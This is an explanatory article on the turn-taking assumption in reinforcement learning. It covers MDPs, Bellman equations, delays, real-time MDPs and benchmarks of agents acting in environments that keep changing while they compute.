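# The turn-taking assumption in reinforcement learning, and real-time reinforcement learning

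## How reinforcement learning describes an agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Engineers took the name from experiments on animal learning, where, as Barto explains in the article *Reinforcement Learning*, reinforcement is an event that follows a response and makes the animal more likely to repeat the response. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play backgammon and Go, to make robots walk and, more recently, to train language models that write code or operate a computer.

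Reinforcement learning divides a problem into an *agent*, which learns and makes decisions, and an *environment*, which is everything else. In the standard formulation, the two take turns. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent observes the result before acting again. The environment does not change while the agent is choosing an action. This describes backgammon reasonably well, but it poorly describes a robot arm already in motion. Real-time reinforcement learning deals with environments that keep changing while the agent chooses.

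Turn-taking and real-time reinforcement learning share one vocabulary. The usual reference is Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Its third chapter, *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, explains the model using the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office.

### One cycle of the loop

The robot runs on a battery, and its learning agent decides what to do next based on whether the charge is high or low. At either level, the robot can search for cans or stay where it is and wait for someone to bring one. When the charge is low, it can also drive back to its base and recharge.

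A cycle starts with an *observation*: the charge is high. On that basis the agent picks an *action*, say searching, and the robot goes off to search. The agent then receives a number, the *reward* (here, how many cans the robot found), along with a new observation: the charge is now low. With that observation the next cycle begins. Sutton and Barto number the steps $t = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ and write $S_t$ for the state at step $t$, $A_t$ for the action the agent takes there and $R_{t+1}$ for the reward that follows, so that a whole history of interaction is one long string:

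$$S_0, A_0, R_1, S_1, A_1, R_2, S_2, A_2, R_3, \ldots$$

A *state* describes the situation, including everything about the past that affects the future. An observation is what the agent sees, which may be less. The can-collecting robot observes the full state, and much of the theory assumes that agents do. When an agent observes less than the full state, researchers call the problem partially observable.

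Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment. A robot's motors, wheels and sensors therefore belong to the environment, and so does the mechanism that computes the reward. The agent is little more than a rule for choosing actions and a procedure for improving that rule.

The outcome of an action can depend on chance. For example, a robot that sets out to search with a full battery may or may not come back with a full battery. A *transition probability* is the chance of reaching a given next state from the present state and action. Sutton and Barto include the reward too and write $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$. They leave most of the robot's figures as symbols, so the numbers below are invented for illustration, except for their penalty of −3 when the battery goes flat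 and the robot has to be rescued.

| Charge now | Action | Charge next | Probability | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | search | high | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | search | low | 0.5 | 2 |
| high | wait | high | 1 | 1 |
| low | search | low | 0.6 | 2 |
| low | search | high, after a rescue | 0.4 | −3 |
| low | wait | low | 1 | 1 |
| low | recharge | high | 1 | 0 |

States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto advise reading this as a requirement on the state. If something that happened an hour ago still affects what comes next, the state has to include that information.

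The agent chooses actions according to its *policy*, a function $\pi$ that gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each available action $a$ in each state $s$. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every time.

### Return, value and the Bellman equation

With a low battery, waiting gives the highest immediate reward, an average of one can. Searching gives an average of zero, because the penalty for a flat battery cancels the reward for the cans collected. Recharging gives no immediate reward but may still be the right choice, because it makes good searches possible later. Making this precise requires a measure of long-run reward.

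That measure is the *return*, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The number $\gamma$ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. At $\gamma = 0$ the agent maximizes only the next reward, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 it gives later rewards more weight. Discounting also keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. The discount applies once per step, however long a step lasts.

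The *state-value function* $v_\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The *action-value function* $q_\pi(s, a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes any action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Most reinforcement learning algorithms estimate one or the other.

What makes them possible to compute is that the return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on: $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Values inherit this property. The value of a state equals the reward the agent can expect on the next step, plus the discounted value of the state it can expect to land in, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and the outcomes the environment might produce. In symbols this is the *Bellman equation*, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

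$$v_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_\pi(s')\,\bigr]$$

For the robot under the policy "search when high, recharge when low", with $\gamma = 0.9$, the equation gives a high charge the value $2 + 0.9 \times (0.5\,v(\text{high}) + 0.5\,v(\text{low}))$ and a low charge the value $0 + 0.9\,v(\text{high})$. Solving the two equations together gives about 13.79 for high and 12.41 for low. When the charge is low, the action values are 12.41 for recharging, 12.17 for waiting and 11.67 for searching, so recharging is slightly better than waiting even though it earns no immediate reward.

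A policy is *optimal* if no other policy achieves a higher value in any state. The optimal values obey a Bellman equation of their own, in which the best action replaces the average over the policy's actions:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s', r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,\bigr]$$

The robot's policy passes this test, since in each state it already takes the action with the highest value.

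An agent rarely starts with the table of probabilities, so it has to estimate values from experience. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989, does this one step at a time. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and seeing reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the agent moves its estimate $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, which is the right-hand side of the optimal equation with one observed outcome in place of the average. Once the estimates are good, the agent can act well without a model of the environment by picking the action with the largest $Q$.

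### Actions that last longer than a step

Each of the robot's choices counts as a single step, although a search or a trip back to base can take any length of time. Sutton and Barto allow this, writing that "the time steps need not refer to fixed intervals of real time". A step can be any stage in a series of decisions, and their examples range from setting the voltage on a motor to deciding whether to go to graduate school. But the model doesn't account for the difference in duration between a ten-minute search and a one-minute wait, because the return discounts both by a single factor of $\gamma$.

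A *semi-Markov decision process*, or semi-MDP, includes how long each action takes, which an ordinary MDP leaves out. For each state and action, it specifies the expected total discounted reward while the action lasts, and the joint probability of the next state and the time taken to reach it. For example, flying and driving to a distant city end in the same place, but a semi-MDP also represents the fact that flying gets there hours earlier. In the Bellman equation, the value of the next state is then discounted by $\gamma^k$ instead of $\gamma$, where $k$ is the time the action took.

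An *option* is an action that can last for several time steps. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, define it by its policy, the probability of stopping in each state, and the set of states in which the agent may start it. Their example is opening a door. The agent can start the option only where there is a door. It then follows the policy to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and the option stops when the door is open. An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step.

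Sutton and colleagues show that an agent that chooses only among options in an MDP, and carries each one through to its end, faces a semi-MDP. They also consider an agent that can stop an option early. At each step, it can compare the value of continuing the option with the value of stopping and choosing again, and switch when switching is worth more.

### The loop in software

Most experiments in the field run on simulated environments, and the software follows the mathematics closely. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) introduced a library whose interface became the de facto standard; the version that developers now maintain is Gymnasium. In outline, a program that uses it looks like this:

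```
observation, info = env.reset()
finished = False
while not finished:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    finished = terminated or truncated
```

Calling `reset` draws a starting state and returns the first observation. Calling `step` with an action draws the next state from the transition probabilities and returns a new observation and a reward. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation of *Env*, `step` also returns diagnostic information and two flags for the end of an episode. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) write in *Gymnasium* that `step` "is the only mechanism of moving the simulation forward".

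The environment in such a program is a set of numbers in the computer's memory, and only `step` changes them. Whether `agent.act` takes a microsecond or a week to choose an action, the next call to `step` starts from the same state. Gymnasium lets developers cap the length of an episode, and the `truncated` flag marks episodes that reach the cap. The cap is a number of steps, so a slow agent gets as many moves as a fast one.

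Physics simulators keep a clock, but it advances only inside `step`. Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a four-legged robot and a simulated copy of it. As they describe in *The Open Ant*, a simulator usually applies the action, advances simulated time and then reads the observation. No simulated time passes between that observation and the next action. On their physical robot, time does pass in between, and they had to account for it in their scheduling.

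Agents built on language models learn in the same kind of loop. *VisGym*, a 2026 collection of tasks for models that handle images and text, has a `step` function that tries to read an action from the model's text. If the text is malformed, *VisGym* returns the message "invalid format" and applies no action. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write out the loop and make the waiting explicit with the keyword `await`, which delays the transition until the model has finished both its reasoning and its action, however long that takes. They note that coding, mathematics and most computer-use tasks follow this pattern in training.

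### Where computing time would have to go

Choosing an action takes computation. An agent with a table of action values looks through one row. A robot's controller may have to evaluate a neural network, and a language-model agent may generate hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) before it outputs an action. The time the agent's model needs to turn one observation into one action is its *inference time*. Learning also takes time, because each update of the kind Q-learning makes requires more computation.

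Inference time would fall between $S_t$ and $A_t$ in the sequence of states, actions and rewards, but the two share a subscript because the theory treats seeing the state and acting on it as simultaneous. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a function that returns probabilities, and it has no running time. The transition probabilities depend on the state and the action but not on how long the agent took to decide, and discounting depends on the number of steps. A semi-MDP does measure time, but only from the start of the action, so it leaves out the time spent choosing that action. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, a paper on robot control, argues that neither MDPs nor semi-MDPs capture changes in the environment while the agent computes.

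The program does not pass the running time of `agent.act` to `env.step`, and the standard loop can represent the agent only as a function from states to actions. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) describes the agent instead as a procedure that takes time to run once the environment advances on its own schedule.

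## What the turn-taking assumption says, and when it is true

Accounts of the standard loop often leave the turn-taking assumption unstated. For example, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) numbers the steps of the loop and goes straight from the agent's choice of action to the environment's response. The same chapter gives traffic control and data-center cooling as examples of tasks without a natural end, and in both the environment keeps changing while the controller computes.

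Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, state the assumption as a formula and call it turn-based interaction. With a finite set of actions, the probability $\kappa$ (kappa) of passing from one state to the next is

$$\kappa(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) = \sum_a p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a)\,\pi(a \mid s_t)$$

The state $s_t$ appears twice on the right-hand side, as the state in which the policy $\pi$ chooses an action and as the state to which the transition probabilities $p$ apply that action. The turn-taking assumption allows the same symbol to be used for both.

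### Four claims in one

Anyone who uses this formula for a physical system makes four assumptions. People tend to treat them as one, but some can be false while others are true.

The formula expresses the *frozen state* claim that nothing in the environment changes between the observation and the action that responds to it. When this claim fails, the agent acts on a stale observation, which no longer matches the environment.

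*Free computing* is the claim that taking longer to decide does not reduce the agent's reward. This is false in chess with a clock, because the board does not change while a player thinks but each minute of thought uses up the player's time. *Environment types* (2004), a lecture for an artificial intelligence course at the National University of Singapore, calls this kind of environment semidynamic, meaning that the environment stays the same as time passes but the agent's score changes. An environment is static if it does not change while the agent deliberates, and dynamic if it does.

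The chess example depends on leaving the clock out of the state. Strictly, the state has to include the time left, because it affects the rest of the game. The state then changes while the player thinks, so frozen state fails as well. Separating the two is still useful, because a long think does not make a plan for the board out of date. It only leaves the player less time for later moves.

An environment can also keep changing during inference without hurting the agent's performance. *GTAGym* (2026) tests agents on tasks inside a large commercial video game, which normally pauses during inference. Without the pause, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol still completed every on-foot and indoor navigation task, but it failed every task that involved following a target, intercepting one or evading the police. The delay matters less in navigation because buildings stay in place during inference,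 while a fleeing car keeps moving.

*Full control* is the claim that every state gets an action the agent chose. Suppose an environment advances every 50 milliseconds and the agent needs 200 milliseconds to decide. On three steps out of four the agent has nothing to submit, so the environment needs a default action. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) shows that the software change can be as small as replacing `action = agent.act()` with `action = agent.act() or DEFAULT_ACTION`. *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference* (Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2024) notes that the usual defaults are to remain still or to repeat the last action. The choice between them can matter a great deal. For example, a car halfway round a bend follows a different path if the wheel is released than if it is held in position.

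An agent can have full control even if the state keeps changing while it chooses an action. In Ramstedt and Pal's formulation, the agent has exactly one time step to choose its next action, so it supplies an action on every step. Each action responds to an observation that is one step old, though.

The remaining claim, *harmless blocking*, is that the program may stop the environment during inference and again during learning. In the sequential loop that Riemer and colleagues describe, a cycle takes the sum of the environment's step time, the inference time and the learning time. Their Game Boy runs at about 59.7 frames per second, or 16.7 milliseconds per frame. If an agent needed 20 milliseconds to choose an action and 50 to learn, a cycle would take about 87 milliseconds. This only slows training in a simulator that stops for the agent, but on a console that keeps running, about five frames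 would pass for every action.

Blocking is a separate claim from frozen state because an agent can learn after it acts. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* proposes this order, which lets the agent respond promptly to what it has just seen. But the agent may still be updating when something else happens.

### Seven cases

| Case | Is the state frozen? | Is computing free? | Does every state get a chosen action? | Can inference and learning block harmlessly? |
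|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess without a clock | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess with a clock | The board is; the clock is not | No | Yes, until time runs out | No, both use up the clock |
| Tetris with falling pieces | No | No | Only if the agent keeps up with the game | No |
| Pokémon Blue | In effect, yes | Yes for finishing the game, no for racing | No, but missed frames rarely matter | Yes for finishing, no for racing |
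| Robot arm in motion | No | No | Only if the controller keeps up | No |
| Code repository that others edit | Only in a private copy | Yes, if nobody changes what the agent has read | Only in a private copy | Only in a private copy |
| Live web page | No | Depends on the task | No | Depends on the task |

The standard loop exactly fits chess without a clock, because the board stays the same whether the program searches for a second or a month before it moves.

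Some versions of Tetris wait for the player to act, and others don't. Riemer and colleagues note that in the console game, a player who waits indefinitely loses, because each piece has to be in position before it lands. Researchers can also write Tetris as a turn-based puzzle. *Finding the Time to Think* had to make a real-time variant of an existing Tetris environment so that pieces would fall while the agent plans. An agent's Tetris score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the pieces fell during inference.

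In Pokémon Blue, whether the turn-taking assumption holds depends on the scoring. The player sets the pace, so a slow policy can still finish the game. But a large community of speed runners competes to reach milestones in the shortest time, and even their fastest runs take hours. Time spent computing doesn't affect a score based on whether the agent wins a battle, but it lowers a score based on battles won per hour.

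The turn-taking assumption fails most clearly for a robot arm. In *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments*, an arm moves at constant speed towards an egg and has to stop when a person presses a button. The arm keeps moving while the agent computes. Sutton and Barto point to the same issue in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, where they write that learning fast, smooth arm movements requires direct control of the motors and low-latency information about the positions and velocities of the arm's parts.

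The last two cases are harder to classify. Schneider and colleagues describe coding and most computer use as naturally static. That is right for coding if one agent works alone, but other people and agents often work on the same code. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) found that 79.4% of pull requests (proposed changes) from AI agents overlapped in time with other pull requests. When the study replayed merges for 747 pairs of them, text conflicts occurred in 19.8% of the pairs from the same agent and 41.7% of the pairs from different agents. Because a pull request can stay open for days, these figures are weaker evidence than a count of files that changed during a single decision.

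Such changes do happen while agents work. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a project where one coding agent created a file of Markdown test data. Another agent, working on JSON, overwrote the file, and the first agent unknowingly continued with the wrong data.

One way to restore the frozen state is to give each agent its own copy of the repository. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) calls this the mainstream approach and points out that the problem comes later, when the copies have to be merged. It also narrows the frozen-state claim, since an agent can edit correctly if the files it has read stay unchanged while it reasons, even if the rest of the repository changes.

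A private copy of a web page is often impossible. Scripts, timers and network responses change a page whether or not anyone clicks, and according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026), an outside program has no standard way to freeze a page while it decides what to do. Standard benchmarks for computer-use agents hide this problem because they wait for the agent between actions, as Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) note in *Gym-Anything-RT*.

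A slow agent can still do well on a changing page. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents and people tasks such as winning a live auction or reserving a cinema seat before someone else takes it. GPT-6 Astra completed 52.2% of the web tasks, and the human participants completed 7.3%. People did better in games, with 72.0% against 31.7% for the best agent. They acted every 0.87 seconds on average in the games, while the agents took between 2.9 and 11.1 seconds. Tang and colleagues attribute the agents' lead on the web to their knowledge of such sites and their ability to absorb detailed instructions quickly. The participants may have needed the time to understand unfamiliar rules.

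### When a change matters

A state can change in ways that make no difference to the best action. Aggarwal and Welleck needed a rule for separating those cases from tasks that really demand speed, because they were building 100 small games to measure exactly that. Their rule considers some delay between observation and action, together with a short window of recent images, and sets three conditions:

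- An agent that knows only its own past actions and their timing cannot always choose the best delayed action. This excludes tasks that a memorized schedule can solve.
- An agent that also sees the recent images can always choose it. This excludes tasks that depend on luck or on something seen long ago.
- At least one useful action loses value during the delay because the task itself has changed.

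To state the last condition, let $H$ be everything the agent has seen so far, and let $H^\tau$ be the same history after a further time $\tau$ in which the agent did nothing new. $Q(H, a)$ is the expected outcome of taking action $a$ next and playing optimally afterwards. The action must be worth less after the wait, and its advantage over doing nothing must also have shrunk, while success remains possible:

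$$Q(H^\tau, a) - Q(H^\tau, \text{no-op}) < Q(H, a) - Q(H, \text{no-op})$$

In one of the games, the agent enters a code on an on-screen keyboard that rotates. A click aimed at a key's current position loses its advantage as the key moves away, and the recent images show which way the key is moving. The same visible motion must account for all three conditions, so a moving decoration beside a static puzzle does not qualify.

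Aggarwal and Welleck's test is stricter than asking whether turn-taking holds. It picks out tasks in which an agent can see a change coming and has to act in time. A countdown alone does not satisfy it, so chess with a clock fails, even though computing uses up the player's time. A change that nothing on the screen foreshadows, such as a sudden rival bid, does not satisfy it either, even though it can put a slow agent at a disadvantage.

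### Four defences

*Steps can be any length.* Sutton and Barto do not tie a time step to a fixed interval, so a slow agent could take longer steps, but this would not remove the error caused by its delay. Suppose a delivery robot rolls down a corridor at one meter per second and needs half a second to recognize a doorway and decide to turn. It begins the turn half a meter late. Lengthening the step from one second to ten increases the time between decisions, but the robot still travels half a meter between seeing the doorway and starting to turn.

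A better version of this defence starts the step at the observation and includes the half second of computing, so that choosing "turn" means "roll on for half a second, then turn". If the inference time and the default action are fixed, these longer steps can form an ordinary MDP. If the default is to repeat the last action, the state has to include that action too. Ramstedt and Pal prove a result of this type for a delay of exactly one step.

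However, the transition probabilities now depend on both the environment and the agent's computer. A larger network or a slower chip produces a different MDP, even though the corridor has not changed. A policy trained in a simulator with instant decisions was trained on the wrong probabilities for this robot. Riemer and colleagues add that the best policy for the coarser problem generally gets less reward than the best policy that could act on every step of the underlying environment.

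The turn-taking assumption is approximately true when inference is fast enough that the environment barely changes before the agent acts. Much practical work relies on this, and it is often justified. In cart-pole, a classic problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, the original designers chose intervals so short that the pole could not fall too far between actions. Ramstedt and Pal call negligible inference time a trick, along with pausing the simulator, but the approximation is sound when inference is fast enough. Schneider and colleagues show that their real-time loop also becomes the synchronous loop if the environment updates slowly enough.

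The defence rests on a ratio. Write $\tau_\theta$ for the inference time and $\tau_{\mathcal{M}}$ for the duration of one environment step. Riemer and colleagues give the delay in steps as

$$\left\lceil \frac{\tau_\theta}{\tau_{\mathcal{M}}} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. On the Game Boy, an agent that decides in 10 milliseconds acts one frame late. One that takes ten seconds acts 598 frames late. Aggarwal and Welleck report that current agents often take more than ten seconds to choose a single action. Riemer and colleagues expect the problem to grow with the models, since recent progress in machine learning has come with larger networks and longer inference times.

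Aggarwal and Welleck ran identical games at different speeds to measure how much performance drops when a game does not wait for the model's decisions. GPT-6 Astra passed 9% of the games live, 57% when they ran 64 times slower, and 75% when they paused for each decision. At the slower speed, a ten-second decision takes up only about 0.16 seconds of game time, so even small delays can lower the pass rate. Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate only from 58% to 66% on versions of the games that do not require real-time interaction, and from 8% to 9% on the live ones.

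These games were chosen because they demand speed, so the loss on an average task should be smaller. At the other extreme, an agent in the *GTAGym* navigation results can miss many frames and still succeed. Inference has to be fast relative to the changes that matter to the decision, and these often happen much more slowly than new frames arrive.

Semi-MDPs model duration, but only from the start of the action. In the travel example, the last seat on the plane may sell while the traveller is still comparing flying with driving, and an ordinary semi-MDP does not represent that. Travnik and colleagues, including Sutton, who helped to develop the options framework, raise this objection in *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* (2018).

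The objection applies to the usual way of setting up a semi-MDP, which a modeller can repair. Riemer and colleagues build a semi-MDP that includes the delay and the default behavior during it. The defence therefore has some force, because the mathematics of variable durations is useful here, but the modeller still has to add the missing time and specify what happens during it.

*The pause comes from how people use MDPs.* Ramstedt and Pal write that MDPs are "often used in a way that wrongfully assumes" the state does not change during action selection. They use the MDP to represent only the environment and describe the interaction separately, so the same environment can run in turns or in real time. *Finding the Time to Think* follows them with a real-time protocol that keeps the same MDP and return and changes only how the agent and environment exchange actions.

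This is correct as a statement about the transition probabilities, because nothing in $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ refers to a pause. But the standard algorithms still assume a pause when applied unchanged. The Bellman equation combines $\pi(a \mid s)$ with $p(s', r \mid s, a)$ for the same $s$, and Q-learning credits each reward to the state the agent saw and the action it chose there. In real time, that action takes effect in a later state. Ramstedt and Pal note that the state alone is then no longer enough to predict the future, because the prediction also requires the action already under way.

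Riemer and colleagues argue that the definition of an MDP is incomplete because it lacks a rule for what the environment does when the agent has supplied no action, and they add one. If the list of actions already includes doing nothing, this addition changes little, so their disagreement with Ramstedt and Pal is mostly about where to write the rule down.

### Neighboring ideas

Several other features of a problem resemble the failure of turn-taking, and a problem can have any of them without it.

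*Discrete time* means that the model advances in steps. Sutton and Barto restrict themselves to it for simplicity. Real-time environments can also advance in steps, as the Game Boy does. A continuous-time model still has turn-taking, in effect, if it assumes that the agent responds to each state instantly.

*Partial observability* also occurs in turn-based games. In poker, players can't see their opponents' cards, but the game doesn't advance until the player whose turn it is decides. In real-time Pac-Man, an agent might see the entire maze and still act too late, because the ghosts move while it plans. This delay also makes the current state partially observable, because an agent acting on a stale observation knows the past state exactly but can only predict the current one.

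*Non-stationarity* means that the rules of the environment change over time. A ball in flight obeys the same physics throughout, so the transition probabilities stay the same even though the ball moves while the agent computes. *Reactive Reinforcement Learning in Asynchronous Environments* describes synchronous environments as "remaining stationary" while the agent plans and learns, but there the phrase means that they stand still.

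*Simultaneous moves* are choices that players make without seeing each other's. Giving both players in rock-paper-scissors an hour to choose would not change the game. In a real-time game, however, an opponent may make several moves while the agent is still choosing one.

### "Asynchronous" and "real-time"

In work on turn-taking, an asynchronous environment is one that does not wait for the agent. "Asynchronous reinforcement learning" more often refers to a training method. Riemer and colleagues point out that most work under that name runs many simulators and learns from them in parallel. Each process still takes turns with its own simulator, so the turn-taking assumption remains in place.

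Tang and colleagues use "asynchronous" in yet another way. Their "asynchronous models" process an input only after receiving all of it, whereas streaming models take in new information as it arrives. These asynchronous models are therefore poorly suited to asynchronous environments.

"Real-time" also has more than one use. It can mean only that a system learns while it operates, rather than beforehand. For example, the 1995 paper *Learning to Act Using Real-Time Dynamic Programming*, by Barto, Bradtke and Singh, describes a method that updates value estimates while the controller is running. A program can learn this way while playing backgammon, even though the board stays the same until a player moves. A robot has to act in real time even if its policy was fixed at the factory.

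## Fixed delays: adding the pending action to the state

The simplest way to drop the turn-taking assumption is to assume a fixed delay, which is nearly true for a robot that runs the same network on the same chip for every decision. If the delay is also known, the real-time problem becomes an ordinary MDP once the state includes the actions that the agent has chosen but the environment has not yet applied.

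### State and action advance together

Ramstedt and Pal fix the delay at one step, so the environment applies each action while the agent computes the next one. Their real-time process therefore follows pairs $(s, a)$, where $a$ is the *pending action*, which the agent has already chosen and the environment is about to apply. The probability of passing from one pair to the next is

$$\kappa(s', a' \mid s, a) = p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a' \mid s, a)$$

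The environment samples the next state $s'$ based on the current state and the pending action. Meanwhile, the agent samples its next action $a'$ based on the same pair, without seeing $s'$. By the time $a'$ takes effect, the state is already $s'$. The agent has not chosen an action before the first step, so the modeller sets the initial pending action to a fixed action, such as doing nothing.

The policy takes both the state and the pending action as input, because the state alone is no longer enough to predict what happens next. Suppose a delivery robot is one meter short of a doorway. If the pending action is "turn", the robot will soon be facing the door, and if it is "roll on", the robot will soon be past it. The best next action also depends on the pending one, since a robot that has already ordered a turn should not order a second.

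The formulation fits best when inference takes exactly one step. If inference is faster, the action still waits until the next observation, which adds an unnecessary delay. If it is slower, the designer has to split the computation into stages that each fit inside a step. Ramstedt and Pal suggest matching the step length to the inference time, but warn that shorter steps might make existing algorithms perform worse.

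### Two theorems

Ramstedt and Pal build an augmented environment, the *real-time MDP*, from any environment $E$. Its states are the pairs $(s, a)$ and its actions are those of $E$. When the agent picks $a'$ in the pair $(s, a)$, the next pair is $(s', a')$ with probability $p(s' \mid s, a)$, and the reward is $r(s, a)$. The environment stores $a'$ for the next step, so $a'$ affects neither this reward nor $s'$.

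Theorem 1 states that a policy taking turns with the real-time MDP produces exactly the same process as that policy interacting with $E$ in real time. To prove it, write out the turn-based formula for the augmented environment, summing over every action $b$ the policy might pick:

$$\sum_{b} \pi(b \mid s, a)\; p(s' \mid s, a)\; \mathbf{1}[a' = b] \;=\; p(s' \mid s, a)\,\pi(a' \mid s, a)$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a' = b]$ is 1 when the stored action is the one the policy picked and 0 otherwise, so only one term of the sum remains, which gives the formula for the real-time process. The rewards also match, because $r(s, a)$ does not depend on $b$.

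The theorem is useful in practice because a simulator that pauses while the agent chooses an action can train it for an environment that keeps running. The programmer delays each action by one step and adds it to the observation. Ramstedt, Bouteiller and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays*, released a wrapper that does this for any turn-based Gym environment and also supports longer delays.

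Theorem 2 goes the other way and expresses a turn-based game such as chess within the real-time framework. The construction adds one bit to the state, which records whose turn it is and flips on every step. On the agent's turn the board stays still while the agent picks a move. On the environment's turn the board changes according to that move, and the environment ignores whatever the agent picks in the meantime. Chaining two steps together gives

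$$\sum_{a'} p(s' \mid s, a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)$$

which is the turn-based formula again. Anyone who looks only at every second step, and ignores the extra bit and the pending action, sees ordinary turn-based play. An algorithm designed for real time can therefore play chess, at a cost of two steps per move.

Ramstedt and Pal point out that the real-time MDP is equivalent to an MDP with a constant one-step delay, which researchers had already studied. They use a separate name because the older model describes the time signals take to travel to and from an agent that decides instantly, while theirs describes the time the agent spends deciding.

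### Longer delays and larger states

With a delay of $d$ steps, the state has to carry all $d$ pending actions. Derman, Dalal and Mannor (2021), in *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies*, describe them as a queue. On each step the environment applies the oldest action, the others move up one place and the agent's new choice joins at the back. The augmented state is

$$x = (s, a_1, \ldots, a_d) \in \mathcal{S} \times \mathcal{A}^d$$

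*Delay-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2020) proves a version of Theorem 1 for any number of steps. The reduction is much older. The thesis *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces it to a 1987 book by Bertsekas for delayed actions and to a 1992 paper by Altman and Nain for delayed observations.

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, treated delays in observations, in the effects of actions, and in costs or rewards together. For constant delays, late observations and late actions are the same problem for the agent. Whether its observations arrive three steps late or its actions take three steps to work, each action takes effect three steps after the state it was based on, and the agent knows which actions take effect in between. Only the total delay matters, so a modeller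 can add inference time to the delays of the camera and the motors.

The equivalence requires rewards to arrive as late as observations do. *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) makes this assumption because an immediate reward would tell the agent something about a state it has not yet observed. For example, a player who guesses a hidden card and immediately hears "correct" knows the card before seeing it.

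The cost of augmentation is size. The number of augmented states is

$$|\mathcal{S}| \times |\mathcal{A}|^{d}$$

A maze with 100 cells and four possible moves has 100 states without delay, 102,400 with a delay of 5 steps, and about 107 billion with a delay of 15. This growth matters most for methods that store one value per state. A neural network can take the pending actions as extra inputs, and the number of inputs grows only in proportion to the delay. That is why, as Ramstedt and colleagues note, deep learning has revived an approach that earlier researchers considered intractable. The network still has to learn what to do for all those combinations of state and pending actions.

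Derman and colleagues bounded the number of rounds needed on the enlarged state space by policy iteration, a classical method that alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to the best action in each state. The number of rounds can grow in proportion to $|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|^d$, but never far exceeds that. Their lower bound rests on a worst case for MDPs in general and, as they acknowledge, does not use the special structure of delay, so a particular delayed problem may be easier.

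### Does a fixed delay cost anything?

A modeller can rewrite any problem with a fixed delay as an ordinary MDP, and the best policy for this augmented MDP is provably also the best policy for the delayed problem. However, that policy may earn much less reward than the best policy of an agent with no delay.

Derman and colleagues show this with an example small enough to solve exactly. A light shows one of two colors and switches with probability $q$ on every step, whatever the agent does. The agent names a color, and $d$ steps later it scores a point if that color matches the light.

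An agent with no delay always scores. A delayed agent last saw the light $d$ steps before its answer counts, and the light shows the same color then only if it has switched an even number of times. Write $m_d$ for the probability of that. After one more step the color still matches if it matched before and the light stayed put, or if it did not match and the light switched:

$$m_{d+1} = (1 - q)\,m_d + q\,(1 - m_d)$$

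Subtracting one half from both sides turns this into $m_{d+1} - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2q)\,(m_d - \tfrac12)$. Each extra step of delay therefore multiplies the agent's edge over random guessing by $1 - 2q$. Since $m_0 = 1$,

$$m_d = \frac{1 + (1 - 2q)^d}{2}$$

If $q$ is at most one half, the agent's best strategy is to name the last color it saw, so this match rate is also the best possible. Derman and colleagues work with lights that switch at least half the time. There the agent guesses that the light alternates at every step, and the result is the same with $q$ replaced by $1-q$.

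| Chance of switching, $q$ | $d = 1$ | $d = 5$ | $d = 12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

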